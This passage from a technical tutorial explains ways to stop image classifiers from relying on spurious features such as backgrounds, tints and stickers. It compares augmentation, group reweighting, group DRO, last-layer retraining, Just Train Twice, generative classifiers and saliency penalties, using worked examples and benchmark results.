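Converting the pictures to greyscale removes a spurious hue but often leaves a difference in brightness. By the brightness formula given earlier, a wooden table with RGB values (150, 100, 60) has a brightness of 110, and a white table might have 240. The lemon (199) and the lime (133) are both brighter than the wood and darker than the white table. A classifier could therefore still tell the tables apart by whether the fruit is brighter or darker than the table at its edge, even if the program also changed each picture's brightness at random.

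Blur and lower resolution remove fine patterns. Shrinking a 448×448 photograph to 32×32 by averaging combines 196 old pixels (14 × 14) into each new one, so a single pixel 155 levels brighter than its surroundings raises the average by only 0.8 of a level. Shrinking helps only if the mark was there beforehand. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, a pixel planted directly in 32×32 pictures still misled the network.

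Lower resolution can't remove larger or smoother features:

- Background colour and differences in lighting survive, as do large shadows.
- An object that is always 112 pixels left of centre is still 8 pixels left of centre after shrinking.
- A sticker 56 pixels wide becomes 4 pixels wide, with almost its full contrast.

Random shifts can keep the classifier from using position as a spurious feature, as long as the fruit stays in the frame. Random brightness changes weaken the link between overall lighting and class, but the sticker requires a different method.

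Against the camera and compression traces described earlier, blur, colour jitter and greyscale were only a partial remedy.

A program can add a colour or pattern at random instead of removing it, so that it no longer goes with the class. Alavi tested this on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. Each picture had a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating, each of which matched the class 95% of the time. After ordinary training, the network correctly classified 99.2% of new pictures with the same mix, but 0.0% of the worst group. After training with all four features assigned at random, it reached 70.9% on the worst group, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. Random tints suit cats and dogs, because colour does little to distinguish them, but not lemons and limes, because colour helps to tell them apart.

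### When the groups are labelled

Sometimes the pictures can't change, but someone has recorded the spurious feature in each one. The training program can then use the groups, which are the combinations of class and feature. If L_g is the average loss on group g, n_g its number of pictures, n the total and G the number of groups, three possible goals for training are:

ordinary loss = Σ_g (n_g / n) × L_g

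balanced loss = (1 / G) × Σ_g L_g

worst-group loss = max_g L_g

With the original lemons and limes, the two small groups make up only 5% of the ordinary loss but half of the balanced loss.

One way to balance the groups is to draw pictures from the small groups more often. Each of the 50 exceptions would appear 19 times as often as an ordinary picture. In the two-number model, this has the same effect at the start of training as the 900 new photographs. But the network trains on the same 50 fruits repeatedly, and once it has memorised them, they have little further influence. The other way is to discard pictures until every group has 25, leaving 100 in all. On Waterbirds, this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 training pictures.

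Sagawa and colleagues minimised the worst-group loss instead, with a method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). Each group has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. In simplified form, the program repeats two steps:

1. Multiply each q_g by e^(η × L_g), where η is a small constant, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
2. Adjust the network to reduce Σ_g q_g × L_g.

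Suppose the four fruit groups each start with a weight of 0.25, each large group has a loss of 0.1, each small group has a loss of 2.0, and η is 0.1. After one step, each large group has a weight of 0.226 and each small group has a weight of 0.274. The small groups keep gaining weight until their losses fall.

This fails if the network memorises the training pictures, because every group's loss is then close to zero. With the usual settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 76.9%. A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented memorisation and raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. Small groups are easier to memorise, so Sagawa and colleagues then added C / √n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training pictures in the group. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, and adding it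 raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

Kirichenko and colleagues left most of the network alone. They trained it in the ordinary way, discarded its last layer, and trained a new one on a small set with equal groups. If f(x) is the list of values that the earlier layers produce for picture x, the new layer minimises

Σᵢ loss(W × f(xᵢ) + b, yᵢ) + λ × Σ |W|

where yᵢ is the correct class, W and b are the new layer's weights and biases, and the sum over i covers the balanced pictures. The λ term pushes unhelpful weights to zero. To use more of the data, the team averaged the results from ten random balanced subsets.

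Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared balancing with the more complicated methods. All the worst-group accuracies in this table are for a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds:

| Training | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Kirichenko and colleagues | Alavi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7% | 85.5% | 74.9% | 74.1% |
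| Small groups drawn more often | 88.0% | 87.6% | – | – |
| Large groups cut down | – | 89.1% | – | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 87.1% | – | 86.3% |
| New last layer | – | – | 92.9% | 92.2% |

The figures for ordinary training differ by 22 points, more than the gap between any two remedies. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the combination and epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. This selection raised even ordinary training to 85.5% worst-group accuracy. They also found that removing examples from the large groups worked as well as group DRO, within the margin of error. Averaged over two image and two text benchmarks, an epoch took 5 minutes with the reduced groups and 39 with group DRO.

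Retraining the last layer had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on validation pictures that the other methods used only to choose settings. A builder who has such pictures can reasonably train on them. Retraining also lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because the background helps the classifier on pictures with the usual mix of backgrounds.

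### When a new last layer is not enough

A new last layer can use only the features that the earlier layers already detect. In the Waterbirds experiment, even the network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds recognised birds well on a grey background, so it had learned features of the birds themselves. Its pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many birds, may explain this.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained ResNet-20s from random weights on pictures with a digit above a vehicle. When the digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of the pictures, a network given a new last layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as one trained on vehicles alone, but it could not when the digit matched in every picture.

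The classifier for Alavi's cats and dogs was harder to repair. Retraining the last layer on labelled groups reached only 43.6% on the worst group, and group DRO 34.4%, compared with 70.9% for assigning the four features at random. Each feature misleads 5% of the time, so the expected number of training pictures where all four mislead is 8,000 × 0.05⁴ = 0.05, and weighting can't help with a group that has no pictures. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that on medical data, retraining the last layer could improve results on the worst group but left the network susceptible to spurious features.

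For a small network trained from random weights, training a new last layer is therefore a quick test, not a dependable repair. With 1,024 inputs and two classes, the layer has 2,050 parameters, which is a lot to fit with 100 balanced pictures. Global average pooling would reduce this to 130. If accuracy in the small groups stays low, the next step is to retrain the whole network on balanced groups.

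### Guessing the groups from the network's errors

If nobody has labelled the groups, the network's mistakes may reveal them. The Just Train Twice method first trains a network for a limited number of epochs and lists the training pictures it gets wrong. It then trains a second network on a set where each listed picture appears many times. A first network that sorted the fruit by table would get exactly the 50 exceptions wrong, and repeating those 19 times would balance the groups.

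This depends on stopping the first network's training at the right moment. The list is empty if that network trains until it has memorised the exceptions, or if the table matches the fruit in every picture. Mislabelled pictures are a separate problem. Ten limes labelled as lemons would probably be on the list, and the second network would be trained on each wrong label 19 times.

Published results for Just Train Twice vary with how much group-label information it gets. In Alavi's comparison, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.1% to 80.6%, but Idrissi and colleagues measured 85.6% with it and 85.5% with ordinary training. They used group labels in the validation set to choose the settings for both methods. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four benchmarks, fell by 19.7 points for Just Train Twice and 15.6 points for ordinary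 training. Having a few hundred validation pictures with group labels may therefore matter more than the choice of method.

Balancing the classes requires no group labels and reached 86.1% on Waterbirds. It helps there because fewer than a quarter of the training birds are waterbirds. It would have no effect on a training set of 500 lemons and 500 limes, because those classes are already balanced.

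Alavi used the classifier's errors to find the spurious feature rather than the groups. For each class, one AI model described the pictures that the classifier got wrong or was unsure about, and those it got right most confidently. Another model turned the differences into guesses, such as "the background matters", and the program tested each guess by editing pictures. On Waterbirds, this identified the background as the spurious feature. Training with random backgrounds from a ready-made set then gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.5%. With backgrounds from an image generator, it was 80.0%, because many of the edits failed to switch the background between land and water.

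### Modelling how each class looks

An ordinary classifier can stop learning once the table separates the fruits. A generative classifier has to learn more, because it models what a whole picture of each class looks like. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built one from a diffusion model, a network that learns to predict the noise added to a picture. To classify a new picture, the program adds random noise to it and gives the network each class name in turn. It chooses the class for which the network predicts the noise best:

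answer = the class c with the smallest average of (predicted noise given c − actual noise)²

All the networks in their comparison started from random weights, and the team used no group labels, even for choosing settings. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 79.4% for the generative classifier, 32.2% for ordinary training and 32.9% for Just Train Twice. Larger ordinary networks did no better. But the generative classifier used a pretrained program to compress the pictures. With a simple compression method computed from the Waterbirds pictures alone, its accuracy fell to 61.7%, almost twice that of ordinary training.

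Training and running the model take a lot of computation. It has 395 million weights and took about three days to train on one NVIDIA A6000 GPU. Classifying one picture took 100 noise samples per class, so choosing among three fruits would take 300 passes through the network instead of one. Li and colleagues call this impractical at present.

The method may also fail when the real feature is unreliable, as fruit colour could be in mixed lighting. In a simplified task with artificial data, a simple generative classifier ignored the spurious feature as long as the real one varied little within each class. When the real feature varied four times as much, the generative classifier did worse than an ordinary classifier on both usual and unusual examples.

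### Marking the pixels to ignore

If someone can mark where the spurious feature is, the training program can penalise the network for responding to it. The basic penalty is

λ × Σₚ (mₚ × ∂f/∂xₚ)²

where mₚ is 1 for a pixel to ignore and 0 for a relevant one, and ∂f/∂xₚ is the sensitivity of the network's output f to pixel p, as in a saliency map. Unlike masking, this needs marks only during training.

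The weakness is that a network can be insensitive to tiny changes in a pixel's value in the training picture and still respond strongly to slightly larger ones. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) therefore penalised the largest sensitivity over a range of values for the marked pixels. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so they approximated it in several ways, including random trials and a calculated upper bound.

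One experiment tested small networks on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicates the digit in the training images but not in the test images. Another experiment used photographs of skin growths, in which about half of the harmless growths had a coloured patch nearby.

| Training | Worst group, digits | Worst group, skin growths |
|---|---|---|
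| Ordinary | 22.4% | 51.7% |
| Basic penalty | 85.4% | 63.0% |
| Largest of several random trials | 88.9% | 78.2% |
| Upper bound | 94.7% | 71.5% |

Results on the skin images varied a lot between runs, so the order of the last two methods on those images is uncertain. On the digits, the upper-bound version did about as well with far fewer marks, and marking a fifth of the pictures can be enough. The accuracy of the marks mattered more than their number. Marks that were too large did the most harm because they also covered part of the digit, while marks that were too small did little harm. For a sticker on a banana, drawing a few dozen careful marks is therefore a better use of time than drawing hundreds of rough ones.

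### Language guidance

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, used a language model to try to improve what the network learns. In their explicit method, a fixed language model turns a written description of each class into a list of numbers, and an extra loss pushes the similarities between pictures towards the similarities between their descriptions. Their implicit method passes the image features through a fixed part of a language model before the final layer.

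Both are cheap. On a set of faces, training took 591 and 587 seconds, compared with 576 without guidance. But the gains on spurious features were mostly small:

| Pictures | No guidance | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with a different tint for each class | 16.5% | 18.2% | 18.5% |
| Faces with misleading hair colour | 61.3% | 72.1% | 75.9% |

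The networks still misclassified about four out of five waterbirds on land. Accuracy on the faces improved more, but it was still 68.9% when the team deliberately gave the classes the wrong descriptions. About 70% of the explicit method's gain therefore did not depend on correct descriptions, although Gowda and colleagues attribute the gains to what the descriptions mean. With three fruits, the descriptions would supply only three similarities between different classes, which is very little information about what a lemon looks like.

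### Does removing one feature strengthen another?

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that removing known spurious features may lead a network to rely on others, possibly unknown. Researchers call this the Whac-A-Mole effect. It appears on UrbanCars, a set of pictures where both the background and a nearby object usually match the type of car. In Alavi's test, Just Train Twice closed the accuracy gap caused by misleading backgrounds but widened the one caused by misleading objects.

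This can happen even if the network does not rely on the remaining feature any more than before. Suppose the fruit contributes 2 to the margin, the table 1 and a sticker 2.5, each with a minus sign when it misleads:

| Misleading features | Before the repair | After removing the table's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker only | 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5, right | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, wrong |
| Table and sticker | 2 − 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, wrong | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, wrong |

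The repair left the sticker's contribution unchanged but stopped the table from compensating for it. Alavi proved that in a simple linear model, removing features one by one can reduce accuracy on individual groups but never lowers the accuracy of the worst group.

This pattern also appeared in photographs of birds with two spurious features, the background and a watermark. When Alavi randomised only the background, accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, but worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both features raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

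A partial repair is also sensitive to editing errors. Alavi randomised only the background, but in 5% of the edited pictures also replaced the bird with one of the other class and kept the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. In those pictures the bird contradicts the label while the watermark usually agrees with it, so the classifier learns to rely more on the watermark. Checking a random sample of edited pictures by eye is worth the time.

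Removing one feature can weaken others. In the study of compression traces, a layer trained only to hide the JPEG setting also made the network less sensitive to resizing and to the camera. Alavi found no such benefit on CIFAR-10. Randomising four of eight planted features lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures in which only the other four were misleading. The results probably differ because compression, resizing and cameras all affect the same fine detail, whereas the planted features were separate. Removing the table's influence is therefore unlikely to remove the sticker's.

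Ghitu and colleagues argue that the main problem is failing to identify every spurious feature, so a good repair depends on searching for them thoroughly. After a repair, the builder should test the classifier again on every combination of the known features, including those it handled well before, and look for new spurious features.

### Matching the remedy to the situation

| Situation | Remedy to try first | Main limitation |
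|---|---|---|
| New pictures are possible | Photograph the missing combinations | Takes the most work |
| The feature is in the background, and a program can find the object | Paste objects onto random backgrounds, or crop | Leaves marks on the object |
| The feature is a fine pattern | Blur or lower resolution | Leaves large marks, lighting and background colour |
| The feature is a hue that the task does not need | Greyscale or random tints | Greyscale leaves differences in brightness |
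| Groups are labelled, and the network is pretrained | New last layer trained on equal groups | Needs features that the network has already learned |
| Groups are labelled, and a small network starts from random weights | Retrain the whole network on equal groups | Needs enough pictures in the smallest group |
| Only the validation pictures have group labels | New last layer trained on those pictures, or Just Train Twice | The first needs useful features, the second careful tuning |
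| The feature's place is known in some pictures | Penalise sensitivity to the marked pixels | Marks must not cover the object |
| The feature matches the class in every picture | New or edited pictures | Reweighting has no exceptions to use |
| Nobody knows the feature | Search for it first, or try a generative classifier | Generative classifiers are slow and costly |
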